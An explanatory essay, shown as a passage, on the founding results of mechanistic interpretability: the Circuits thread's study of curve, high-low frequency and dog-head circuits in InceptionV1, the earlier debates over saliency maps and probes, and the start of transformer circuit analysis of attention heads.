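# The Circuits Thread and Induction Heads as Founding Results of Mechanistic Interpretability

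## Neural networks and interpretability research before 2020

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that studies the internals of trained neural networks to work out what they compute. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. The field began with two results. Between March 2020 and April 2021, a group at OpenAI published the Circuits thread, a series of articles which claimed that patient study of an image classifier's weights can reveal meaningful algorithms. In 2021 and 2022, many of the same people, by then at Anthropic, described the induction head, a two-part mechanism that language models use to continue repeated patterns. They argued that it may account for most of what such models learn from their prompts. Chris Olah, who worked on both projects,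 coined the field's name to distinguish the work from the methods then common in computer vision (Saphra and Wiegreffe, *Mechanistic?*, 2024).

### How a network computes

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple function. This function is usually the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The result is the neuron's activation, and a neuron "fires" when its activation is well above zero. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them slightly, over many examples, in whatever direction reduces the network's error.

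A row of six pixels with brightness 0, 0, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 shows a bright bar on a dark ground. A neuron with weights −1 and +1 on two neighbouring pixels computes 0, 0.9, 0, 0 and −0.7 as it slides along the row from left to right. The ReLU turns the last number into 0, so the neuron fires only where dark changes to bright. A convolution slides one set of weights across an image like this, so that a pattern gets the same treatment wherever it appears. A second neuron, with weights +1 and −1, fires only at the right edge of the bar, with activation 0.7.

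A second layer could contain a neuron that takes input from the first edge detector at one position and the second edge detector three positions further on, each with weight 1, and has a bias of −1. Over the bar, it computes 0.9 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.6 and fires. If only one edge is present, the sum cannot rise above zero, so the neuron does not fire. It appears to detect bars three pixels wide, and anyone who knew what the first-layer neurons respond to could have worked this out from the weights alone. The Circuits thread was a bet that weights could also be interpreted this way in a network with millions of them.

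The Circuits articles study InceptionV1, which a Google team built for a 2014 image-recognition contest under the name GoogLeNet. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu et al., 2014) describes a network with 22 layers of weights, and the counts in its table add up to about 6.8 million weights. Most of the network is a stack of modules that run convolutions of different sizes (1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 positions) side by side and combine the results, with a ReLU after every convolution. The layer labeled 3b outputs a 28 by 28 grid with 480 numbers at each point. Each of the 480 numbers comes from a different detector that is slid over the whole image. The Circuits articles call each detector one neuron, even though it produces 784 activations per image. The weights that link a neuron in one layer to a neuron in the next therefore form a small grid, which one can print and look at.

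InceptionV1 learned from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that the contest version held 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 categories. Paid online workers voted on what each picture showed, and the organisers found only five errors when they checked 1,500 test images by hand. In 2012 the organisers replaced 90 of the categories with dog breeds, bringing the number of breeds to 120, so any network that does well on ImageNet has to learn a lot about dogs. The contest counted an answer as right if the true label was among the network's five best guesses. By that measure, the winning entry of Szegedy and colleagues was wrong on 6.67% of images, but it averaged the predictions of seven networks over 144 crops of each image. A single network using one crop per image was wrong on 10.07%.

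### Transformers, loss and ablation

Modern language models are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* introduced in 2017. These models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predict the next token from the ones before it. They turn each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and then pass the vectors through attention layers and MLP layers.

Elhage and colleagues described how layers communicate, and a lot of later work adopted their description. Each token position has a running total, called the residual stream, which starts as the token's own vector. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something, and adds the result back in. The stream carries information from earlier layers to later ones but does no processing itself. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, so different layers can use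 different parts of it without interfering with each other. At the end, the model converts the stream at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Even a model with no layers could use the direct path from token to output to learn which word tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

Attention layers are the only place where information moves between positions. Each contains several attention heads working in parallel. If x_j is the residual stream at position j, then a head adds to the stream at position i the quantity

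W_O · Σ_j A_ij · W_V · x_j

where the matrix W_V selects what the head picks up at each position, W_O fixes how it writes that down at its destination, and the numbers A_ij, which are never negative and sum to 1 over j, say how much position i attends to position j. The head gets these numbers by comparing a "query" vector computed at i with a "key" vector computed at each j; a better match means more attention. In a language model a mask sets the attention to later positions to zero, because a model that could look ahead would have nothing to predict. Where a head looks and what it copies from there are thus separate matters, with separate matrices.

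The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process each position separately. Each layer consists of neurons much like those in the six-pixel example, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions.

Loss is the usual measure of how well a language model predicts. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over many tokens and measured in nats. A model that gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 nats on that token, and at a probability of one tenth the loss is 2.30 nats. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) report in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that their models' loss is about 0.4 nats lower on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th, which means that the right token typically gets about one and a half times the probability at the later position.

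To test whether part of a network matters for a behaviour, researchers often ablate it. They remove the part's output, or replace it with something uninformative such as its average, then run the network again and see what it can no longer do. Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads, one head at a time. Because ablation is an intervention, it supports causal claims that observation alone cannot. A drop in performance shows that the network relied on the part, but not what the part computes. If performance does not drop, the part may still matter, because another component may have been doing the same work.

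### Vision: saliency maps and feature visualization

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace the study of neural networks' internals back to Geoffrey Hinton, who showed in 1986 that a network can learn to spread concepts over several units, and that single units come to represent recognizable properties of those concepts. When deep learning began to work in practice, Zeiler and Fergus (2014) visualized the filters of an image classifier and found edges in the early layers and increasingly complex patterns in the deeper ones. Karpathy and colleagues (2015) examined the neurons of a text-predicting network and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets and line length.

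By the late 2010s, though, interpretability in computer vision mostly meant saliency maps, which are pictures that mark the pixels that mattered for a given decision. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the network's score would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. A popular variant multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value. For the bar detector above, one can calculate both maps by hand, and also how the second changes if every pixel gets brighter by 1.

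| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Gradient | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Gradient × brightness | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | −0.2 |
| The same, all pixels brighter by 1 | 0 | −1 | 1.9 | 0 | 1.9 | −1.2 |

The gradient map correctly picks out the two edges but doesn't show that the network first finds each edge and then combines them. The last row shows a worse failure, in which pixel 2 changes from irrelevant to strongly negative even though the extra brightness leaves the detector's activation at exactly 0.6. The activation stays the same because the detector responds only to differences between pixels. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) demonstrated this failure in real networks. A constant shift of the input, which had no effect on the model, caused numerous methods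 to misattribute its predictions.

A year later, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) raised a more serious criticism in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, which tested whether the maps depended on the model at all. In one test they replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top down, and checked how the maps changed. In the other they trained a network on images with shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise them and did no better than chance on new images, and compared its maps with those of a properly trained network. Plain gradients passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which takes gradients at the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through each ReLU and produces much sharper maps, failed because its maps stayed the same however much of the network was randomised. Other methods fell in between.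 With integrated gradients, for instance, the shape of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised, even though the signs of the values had become unrelated to those in the original map. Adebayo and colleagues also noted that an edge detector, which uses no model or training data, produces images very similar to some of these explanations. According to a later review, *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two methods fully passed.

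Not all of this verdict has held. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) objected that the choice of images had biased the test. If an image contains only a handwritten digit, a good map of a trained network and a map of a random one may both highlight the digit, so their similarity doesn't show that the method is flawed. Yona and Greenfeld therefore built tasks in which the right answer was known and a random network could not find it. In one, they joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from one of two groups. Guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both halves for an untrained one, and it did as well as the plain gradient. They concluded that the sanity check, done carefully, may be too weak to tell the methods apart. This answers the charge that guided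 backpropagation is useless, but it doesn't justify trusting a map because it looks right. The paper also appeared after the Circuits thread had finished, and in 2020 saliency maps were in serious doubt.

Feature visualization searches for a picture that makes a chosen neuron fire as strongly as possible, rather than identifying which parts of a given picture mattered. The search usually starts from noise and changes the pixels step by step along the gradient. Google's DeepDream images of 2015, in which dogs and eyes appeared in clouds, made a related technique famous, and Olah and others developed feature visualization in articles for *Distill*, an online journal of machine learning. The method is appealing as evidence because it involves an intervention. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues argue in *Zoom In* (2020), the opening article of the Circuits thread, that everything in the finished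 image is there because it made the neuron fire more. They also check real photographs that excite the same neuron, which can reveal a second kind of trigger that the search missed.

The bar detector shows why it is useful to have both, and perhaps the weights too. A search for the input that activates it most would make pixels 3 and 5 bright and pixels 2 and 6 dark, but leave pixel 4 unchanged because the gradient there is zero. The neuron responds as strongly to two thin lines with a gap between them as to a solid bar. If the training pictures contained only solid bars, photographs would not reveal this, but the weights would. Researchers raised serious doubts about feature visualization after 2020, but before then it was the main reason to think that neurons deep in a network might be worth studying individually.

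Earlier work also gave some reason to think that findings about one network might carry over to others. Li and colleagues compared separately trained networks in a 2015 paper on convergent learning, and that line of work found neurons in different networks whose activations were highly correlated. Olah and colleagues considered this only suggestive. A fur detector and a dog-body detector will fire on many of the same pictures, so their activations will be correlated even though they detect different features.

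### Language: probes, attention maps and single neurons

Researchers who studied language models occasionally borrowed saliency maps, but according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, they mostly used other methods, and much of their work would look familiar to today's mechanistic interpretability researchers. The two groups had little contact at first.

Their most common tool was the probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the information. Between 2016 and 2019, such studies produced a long catalogue of which properties could be predicted from which layers. However, a flexible enough probe can learn the task by itself. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that, without proper baselines, many probing methods appeared to extract more information from random vectors than from trained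 ones. Even a sound probe does not show whether the network uses the information the probe finds.

Attention maps seemed more direct, because the weights A_ij can be inspected to see which positions each head attends to. Some heads in BERT, a widely studied transformer from 2018, followed grammatical relations, and both correlational and causal evidence linked attention to syntax. Jain and Wallace, among others, doubted that attention weights explain a model's output. Wiegreffe and Pinter responded to their 2019 paper the same year, and the debate continued for some time.

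A third group looked for meaning in single neurons. In 2017, Radford and colleagues reported the best-known example, a "sentiment neuron" in a network trained only to predict the text of product reviews. Many such studies checked their findings by intervening on the neuron, which most saliency work did not do. Critics replied that a large model cannot be understood one neuron at a time, partly because a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things.

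### Whether deep neurons mean anything

Olah and colleagues began the Circuits thread with the question of whether neurons are meaningful. They write that many researchers took this almost for granted, while many others thought past reports of meaningful neurons were mistaken. Hardly anyone disputed that the first layers contained edge detectors, but researchers disagreed about whether neurons in later layers detected ears, cars or faces.

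The sceptics had evidence. Geirhos and colleagues argued in 2018 that networks trained on ImageNet rely more on texture than on shape, and Brendel and Bethge argued in 2019 that a model that looks only at small patches, ignoring how they fit together, does surprisingly well on the same task. Ilyas and colleagues traced some of the networks' success to patterns that people cannot see. Other work suggested that interpretable neurons matter less than uninterpretable ones, and in 2019 Donnelly and Roegiest re-examined the sentiment neuron. Olah and colleagues grant that many of these papers are more careful than the slogans people took from them. They also argue, seemingly correctly, that the two sides lacked the words to state their disagreement. For example, a neuron that detects dogs and one that detects a texture that nearly always appears with dogs will respond alike to almost every photograph,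 so whether a neuron really means "dog" is a poor question until someone specifies what would count as an answer.

Olah and colleagues call interpretability "pre-paradigmatic," a term from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, because its researchers did not agree on what they were studying, which methods to use, or how to judge the quality of the work. Those from deep learning tended to want a benchmark, a standard test for comparing methods. Those from human-computer interaction preferred to test explanations on users. Both standards measure whether a method is useful. Olah and colleagues proposed evaluating a method by whether its claims are true, and studying a network as a biologist studies an organism, by making statements about it that an experiment could refute.

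Testable claims about a whole neural network are hard to make, because the network is so complicated that few interesting claims about it are both simple and true. They are easier to make about a handful of neurons and the weights between them, because someone who understands the mechanism should be able to predict what editing the weights will change. Olah and colleagues concede that a claim about a dozen neurons explains only a very small part of what the model does. They could only hope that, with enough effort, the small claims would add up.

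## Reading circuits in an image classifier, 2020–2021

Olah and colleagues opened the Circuits thread on 10 March 2020 with three claims:

1. Features are the basic units of neural networks. They correspond to directions, and researchers can study and understand them rigorously.
2. Weights connect features to form circuits, and researchers can study and understand these rigorously too.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different models and on different tasks.

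A direction is a weighted combination of the neurons in one layer. Nearly all the thread's examples are single neurons, the simplest case, but the definition also allows features represented by several neurons together. Most of the circuits have fewer than a dozen features.

Olah and colleagues called the claims "deliberately speculative." They thought it useful to state a strong version of a belief even if it might prove false, and they acknowledged that others had already suggested versions of the claims about features and universality. The programme depended on features and circuits being meaningful. If the universality claim alone were false, researchers could still analyse a network, but they would have to start again with each new one and would do best to focus on a few models that matter a lot to society.

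Distill presented the thread as "early stage exploratory research" and invited short articles on single circuits or small groups of features. Nine articles appeared, mostly about InceptionV1, which has roughly 10,000 neurons, few enough for a group to go through one by one.

### Ten neurons that detect curves

The thread's most thorough case study covers ten neurons in mixed3b (3b above). They respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, each preferring a different orientation. Olah and colleagues call such a group a family. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) chose this family because curve detectors are a modest step beyond edge detectors, which are uncontroversial. Curves are also easy to draw, and the neurons are close enough to the input that one can trace every connection back to it. The team spent months on the work, having expected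 it to take a week.

Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that the neurons detect curves. Four rely only on what makes the neurons fire, and three use the weights.

The first argument is that feature visualization of these neurons always produced a curve, even when the team added a term that rewards variety among the images. This is evidence against a second, equally strong trigger. But feature visualization only finds images that activate a neuron very strongly, so it reveals little about what makes the neuron fire weakly.

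For their second argument, Cammarata and colleagues used photographs to study neuron 379 of the layer, written 3b:379, which fires in 11% of cases. The photographs that excite it most contain curves like the one in its visualization, while those that excite it weakly contain curves that are too flat or slightly turned. Straight lines tend to give a value near zero before the ReLU, and curves turned more than 45 degrees from the preferred orientation give the most negative values. To check whether the neuron was detecting clocks, which appear in many of the top photographs, the team multiplied the activation of each neuron in the previous layer by its weight into 3b:379. This gives the exact contribution of each earlier neuron to the sum. When the team visualized these contributions, they saw the curves in the photographs.

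Nick Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated images. When 3b:379 fired strongly, the image was reliably a curve. But it seldom fires strongly, and many of the images that made it fire weakly contained no curve that Cammarata had noticed. The team therefore weighted each image by how much it added to the neuron's average output, and found that curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of that output.

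Cammarata and colleagues attribute the remaining 45% to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire. Cammarata had started to see afterimages after looking at hundreds of curves, and visualizing the contributions revealed subtle curves he had missed in many of the images. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the main inputs to 3b:379 are themselves line and curve detectors. A picture of their contributions will tend to contain curves whether the photograph has a faint curve or the earlier detectors have misfired.

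The third argument uses drawings, in which the team could control orientation, curvature, colour and fill separately. Simple drawn curves excited the neurons by up to 24 standard deviations more than the average photograph, and colour and fill made little difference. Sharp angles had a weaker effect, which grew as the corner became rounder. Straight edges in a narrow band of orientations also had some effect, as expected, since a straight edge is a curve with an infinite radius. However, barely visible changes to a drawing sometimes shifted the activation by several standard deviations, so the neurons are less reliable than the phrase "curve detector" suggests.

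Finally, the team rotated photographs that excited one detector. As its response faded, its neighbour's rose, and so on around the circle, which indicates that the ten neurons detect the same thing at different orientations. Together they cover most orientations but leave two large gaps and some smaller ones. Other neurons in the layer, which respond to curves in two orientations, help fill these gaps. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) later found more curve detectors there by examining combinations of neurons.

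Most of these tests have long been used in visual neuroscience, where researchers show an animal pictures and record what makes a cell fire. Olah and colleagues concluded that curves cause the neurons to fire and that any other cause must be rare or weak, but they did not rule out a rare second function.

### The weights between curve detectors

The fifth argument is that researchers can read how the network detects curves directly from its weights. Layer 3a, just before 3b, contains simpler curve detectors, and a 5×5 grid of weights connects each of these to each curve detector in 3b. The grids below are made up but follow the pattern that Olah and colleagues found. They show the weights from two 3a detectors, one for arches (∩) and one for cups (∪), to a 3b neuron that detects arches.

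```
From the early arch detector      From the early cup detector

 0  -1  -1  -1   0                 0   0   0   0   0
-1  +3  +3  +3  -1                 0  -2  -2  -2   0
+3  -1  -1  -1  +3                -2   0   0   0  -2
-1   0   0   0  -1                 0   0   0   0   0
 0   0   0   0   0                 0   0   0   0   0
```

The positive weights themselves form an arch. At each point along it, the 3b neuron receives a push if the early detector has found a small piece of arch there, which Olah and colleagues call a "tangent curve" because it runs along the larger curve at that point. A small piece of cup at the same point pushes the other way. If the neuron has a bias of −5, and an early detector has activation 1 wherever it finds its own shape and 0.4 on a straight line, four pictures give these results:

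| Picture | From arch detector | From cup detector | Sum with bias | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An arch along the positive weights | 15 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Small arches at all 25 positions | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A straight line along the second row | 2.8 | −2.4 | −4.6 | 0 |
| A cup whose base covers the middle of the second row | 0 | −6 | −11 | 0 |

The small negative weights around the arch stop the neuron from firing at a texture made of little arches. The sums for the arch, the line and the cup are in the same order as the values Cammarata and colleagues measured for 3b:379 on photographs. In the real network, the early detectors in 3a respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way, while those in 3b don't respond to them, which fits the inhibition in the right-hand grid.

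When the two detectors differ slightly in orientation, the weights are often stronger on the side of the curve where the detectors agree better. The whole pattern also rotates with the orientation of the 3b neuron, so anyone who understands one of the ten largely understands the others. In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) printed the weights among four curve detectors at right angles to one another, chosen because their weights were clean. They found excitation between matching orientations and inhibition between opposite ones.

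This account omits the input that the 3b detectors take from line detectors, which work in a similar way, and from many other neurons through small weights whose role Olah and colleagues did not understand. The 5×5 grids are also a simplification. In InceptionV1, a 1×1 convolution first reduces the previous layer's output to fewer numbers, and the 5×5 convolution works on those. Olah and colleagues multiplied the two sets of weights together, which ignores the ReLU between them.

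The sixth argument is based on how the next layer uses the curve detectors. Their strongest connections go to neurons for circles, spirals and curved surfaces, and the weights arrange the curves as a person would to draw those shapes. This makes it less likely that "curve" is just a convenient label for something the network uses differently.

For the seventh argument, the group built its own curve detectors. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) describe a network whose weights they set by hand instead of training it. Edge detectors feed detectors of short lines, which feed detectors of longer lines and early curves, and these feed the final curve detectors. At every stage, the positive weights follow the tangent of the shape. In a conference talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) said the network had hundreds of neurons over five layers and that a small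 Python program filled in the weights. Rohin Shah, then at DeepMind, reported in the Alignment Newsletter that it has around 50,000 parameters and that one author chose them without looking at the original network. Shah also estimated that the rotational symmetry makes the amount to explain about 50 times smaller, so a few sentences can describe all these parameters.

*Curve Circuits* reports that the artificial neurons approximate the natural ones on drawn curves over a range of radii and orientations. But Shah pointed out that they did not cope with varied colours and textures as InceptionV1's neurons do. This is a serious omission, because finding curves in natural photographs is the difficult part of the task, and Cammarata and colleagues had themselves counted tolerance of colour and texture as part of detecting curves. The artificial neurons show that the algorithm they described can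 do the core of the job, but not how much else the natural neurons do through the small weights that nobody explained.

### High-low frequency detectors

Curve detectors were easy to predict in an image classifier, and neuroscientists had already found them in animals. The thread's method would be of limited use if it only worked for features people already had in mind. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) examines a less predictable family of fifteen neurons in layer 3a. Each fires where fine detail on one side meets smooth, slowly varying colour on the other. This boundary can lie between an object and a blurred background, as with a hummingbird's head feathers or a microphone's grille, or within one object, as with a brushed-metal music player and its shiny screen. Like the curve detectors, these neurons prefer different orientations and together cover the full circle.

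The network could have built this family of neurons in many ways, and its weights show which one it learned. Nearly all the strong inputs come from two groups in the previous layer, one that responds to fine textures and one that responds to coarse ones. A high-low frequency detector has positive weights from the fine-texture group on one side and negative weights on the other, and the coarse-texture group has the reverse pattern. Rotating this arrangement gives the other members of the family. To confirm what the groups respond to, the researchers drew patterns of varying fineness and measured each group's combined response, which varied with the fineness of the pattern but depended little on its orientation. One exceptional neuron detects contrasts in texture and already has its own spatial structure, yet it is weighted like any other fine-texture detector.

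In layer 3b, these neurons feed mainly into neurons that detect the boundaries of objects. Of the twenty 3b neurons with the strongest connections to the family, eight help to detect boundaries. These eight mostly ignore which side has the fine detail, which makes sense if only the change in detail matters. The background of a photograph is often out of focus, so a sudden loss of detail is a useful sign of an object's edge. The researchers had not predicted such a feature and explained its function only after finding it, but the weights are evidence for their explanation beyond its plausibility.

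### Left-facing and right-facing dogs

Both of these families lie in the early layers, so they don't bear directly on the dispute about deep neurons. Olah and colleagues therefore described a circuit that spans four layers and recognizes dog heads facing either way. In the talk, Olah considered whether one dog-head neuron, 4b:409, might instead detect snouts or a kind of fur found only on heads. Its feature visualization shows a snout, eyes and fur arranged roughly as they are on a head, which would be odd if the neuron detected only fur.

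The circuit has one pathway for heads that face left and another for heads that face right. The two run in parallel over three layers, with mirror-image features at each stage, and each inhibits the other. A final set of neurons responds to heads facing either way. In a simplified version, let l and r be the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head. The pathways compute ReLU(l − r) and ReLU(r − l), and the last neuron adds the results. A clear left-facing head with l = 1 and r = 0.1 gives 0.9, and so does its mirror image. A jumble of eyes, fur and snout that supports both directions equally gives zero. Olah and colleagues call this pattern "unioning over cases." They had expected something cruder, since the network could have handled both directions by ignoring where the parts of the head were.

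The weights support this reading. Neurons for a head with a neck respond to the head only on the correct side of the neck. At the final step, the weights for the two directions extend from the centre to opposite sides, so the snouts end up in the same place. As causal evidence, Olah reported that removing the detector for right-facing heads and necks caused the network to misclassify animals facing right.

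This circuit is a good counterexample to the idea that image classifiers respond only to texture. It doesn't show how much of InceptionV1's ability to recognize dogs depends on the arrangement of parts, because other connections bypass the two pathways and link features such as eyes and fur directly to the final head detectors. Olah and colleagues planned to return to the circuit and test their account by editing its weights, but none of the thread's nine articles is devoted to it.

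### Neurons with several meanings

Some neurons respond to several unrelated things, and Olah and colleagues call them polysemantic. Neuron 4e:55, for example, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Feature visualization produced whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts as distinct triggers, which suggests that the neuron isn't detecting something subtle they share, such as a pair of round shapes that could be eyes or headlights.

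They regarded these neurons as a major obstacle, because a weight can be interpreted only if one knows what the neurons at both ends respond to. A positive weight from a wheel detector to a car detector means that wheels count as evidence for cars. If each neuron has five meanings instead, the same weight links 25 pairs of meanings. The network may depend on only one of those pairs and use other weights to cancel out the effects of the other 24, and one cannot tell which pair matters from the weight alone. With a third such neuron in the chain, there are 125 combinations. The tests that worked for curve detectors can reveal all five meanings of a neuron, but they cannot determine how much of a weight belongs to each.

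A car detector in layer 4c suggested how polysemantic neurons arise. It responds to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom, and apparently to nothing else. The weights to the next layer spread the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, rather than keeping a neuron for cars. Olah and colleagues named this superposition and proposed that it saves neurons. Later layers can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two do not appear together.

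A toy example shows how this could work. Suppose that one neuron fires for poodles, another fires for beagles, and both fire for cars. Their activations (a, b) are then (1, 0) for a poodle, (0, 1) for a beagle and (1, 1) for a car. A later neuron that computes ReLU(a + b − 1) fires only for the car, and one that computes ReLU(a − b) fires only for the poodle. The first two neurons therefore represent three features. However, a photograph of a poodle with a beagle also gives (1, 1), so the network will wrongly detect a car.

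The idea that superposition saves neurons was a conjecture in 2020. Later researchers developed it into a theory and used it to justify sparse autoencoders. The team's observations support a narrower conclusion, that the mixing of cars and dogs cannot come from an inability to separate them. The network had already separated them before the mixing, since layer 4c had a neuron for cars alone.

If superposition spreads a car feature across several dog neurons, the feature can still be a direction, as Olah and colleagues had allowed, but nobody can find it by looking at neurons one at a time. Olah's group hoped to "unfold" a trained network into one with a neuron for each feature, or to train networks that never become polysemantic, but in 2020 they could do neither.

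### Evidence for universality

Olah and colleagues wrote that they had only anecdotal evidence for universality. They showed curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors from AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. They had also seen a couple of such low-level features in networks trained on Places365, a dataset of scene photographs, and in simple networks they had trained themselves. They thought proper evidence would show that many models form the same features, not just correlated ones, and that the same weights connect them.

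*High-Low Frequency Detectors* gives partial evidence that one family of neurons recurs across networks. It reports similar neurons in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, all between 29% and 33% of the way through the network. The weights in AlexNet, ResNetV2-50 and InceptionV3 show that the detectors are again built from a fine-texture component and a coarse-texture component. This is evidence about a circuit, and much stronger than a resemblance between two pictures. But all these networks are convolutional and were trained to classify photographs, mostly the same ones, so they test the claim about different models much more rigorously than the claim about different tasks.

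The article on equivariance uses the term to mean that a layer holds transformed copies of one feature, as with the ten curve detectors. In a more unusual test, Olah and colleagues trained a new network in which they forced half of the neurons to come in 16 rotated copies. Its accuracy was very poor because they had not tuned it, but it learned counterparts of InceptionV1's curve, boundary and fur detectors. They considered this a successful prediction, and it suggests that the rotated families are more than a pattern people had imposed on the data.

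Olah told the conference audience that some models, such as those trained to play Atari games, seemed largely to lack features with a clear meaning. It was also unclear whether the few early visual features that InceptionV1 and related models shared were typical of their features or exceptions.

### The rest of the thread

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*, sorted all 1,056 neurons of the first five layers into families. Some entries amount to small logical formulas. For instance, a detector of black-and-white images has almost only negative weights from colour detectors, so it fires when none of them do. Readers could click on any neuron to see its strongest connections, which offered some protection against cherry-picked examples. Olah and colleagues acknowledged that the catalogue was rough. They thought some families were real and others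 were convenient groupings, and they had spent only a few minutes on many of the neurons. Many neurons in layer 3b had no simple description, including some that seemed to be early versions of detectors for animal body parts but still responded to many other things.

Two later articles described patterns larger than circuits. In *Branch Specialization*, Voss and colleagues (2021) found that when a layer is split into parallel branches, neurons with related functions group together in the same branch. According to the newsletter Dynamically Typed, all 30 curve-related features of layer 3b lie in one of its four branches. In *Weight Banding*, Petrov and colleagues (2021) studied horizontal stripes in the weights of the last convolutional layer. The stripes form in networks that average each neuron's activations over the whole image after that layer, which discards information about position.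 InceptionV1, ResNet50 and VGG19 have them, but AlexNet, which does not average in this way, has none. Dynamically Typed reports that Petrov and colleagues suggested the stripes are a learned way to preserve information about vertical position. Neither pattern is visible in a circuit of a dozen neurons, and researchers had no obvious reason to expect either one from the circuits they had studied carefully.

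In mid-2020, Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well," including some 80% of those in early vision. This was the team's own judgement, and for most neurons it was based on far less evidence than the team had for curve detectors, although Cammarata and colleagues argued that a feature visualization and some photographs are usually enough to see a neuron's main function. The ten curve detectors that received all seven tests are 2% of the neurons in their layer and 0.1% of those in the network. The hand-built copy was the largest piece of the network that anyone had shown they could rebuild, and its 50,000 parameters equal less than 1% of InceptionV1's 6.8 million weights. Olah also told the audience that no one yet understood any non-trivial neural network, and proposed InceptionV1 as the first one to try to understand completely.

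## From vision to language models: the induction circuit, 2021

Olah left InceptionV1 unfinished and turned to language models for his next large project. The team he led at Anthropic published its first results on 22 December 2021, in the paper by Elhage and colleagues. Language models such as OpenAI's GPT-3 were coming into wide use, and their makers and users kept discovering new abilities and faults in them, sometimes years after training. Elhage and colleagues hoped that reverse-engineering these models could explain such surprises, and perhaps predict them in more powerful successors. They knew of no project on language models comparable to the Circuits thread.

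The team began with models far smaller than those in practical use, with at most two attention layers and no MLPs. GPT-3, by comparison, has 96 layers and alternates attention with MLPs. Attention heads had no counterpart in InceptionV1, so it made sense to study them in isolation first. The team also admitted that it had had much less success understanding MLP layers.

### Reading the weights of an attention head

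The vision work depended on two properties of InceptionV1 that transformers lack. First, a ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which encourages features to align with individual neurons. Nothing similar acts on the residual stream, so rotating every vector in it, and rotating the matrices that read from it and write to it to match, would leave the predictions unchanged. A single coordinate of the stream therefore has no special meaning. Second, the weights of a convolution fix which positions interact, while in an attention head the interactions depend on the text.

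Elhage and colleagues dealt with the first problem by avoiding the intermediate vectors. A head compares positions i and j by multiplying a query W_Q·x_i with a key W_K·x_j, so its attention score is

score(i, j) = x_iᵀ · W_QK · x_j, where W_QK = W_Qᵀ · W_K

The softmax function then converts the scores into the attention weights A_ij by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. The scores depend on W_Q and W_K only through their product W_QK, so doubling W_Q and halving W_K would change nothing. Similarly, what the head copies depends only on the product W_OV = W_O · W_V.

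In a one-layer model, the head reads token vectors directly. If W_E is the matrix that turns tokens into vectors, and W_U is the one that turns the final stream into a score for each possible next token (a logit), the two products extend all the way to tokens:

- The QK circuit, W_Eᵀ · W_QK · W_E, gives the score for every pair of a current token and an earlier token. It determines where the head attends.
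- The OV circuit, W_U · W_OV · W_E, gives the effect of attending to each token on the logit of every possible next token. It determines what the head does with what it finds.

Each circuit is a table with one row and one column per token. A vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens gives 2.5 billion entries, but a person can look up any entry and see which pair of words or word pieces it concerns. The two circuits can also be studied separately. If researchers record a model's attention weights and hold them fixed, the logits become a linear function of the tokens, and the contributions of different paths through the model add up.

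### What one layer can and cannot do

A head in a one-layer model connects three tokens: the earlier one it attends to, the current one, and the predicted one. Elhage and colleagues call such patterns skip-trigrams. For instance, if "Israel" appears earlier in a text and the current token is "K", one head raises the probability of "nes", the next piece of "Knesset".

The split into two tables also explains some odd mistakes. Suppose a head attends back to "keep" from both "in" and "at" to predict "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". What it copies from "keep" is the same in both cases, so it must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. The team found many such errors in the weights.

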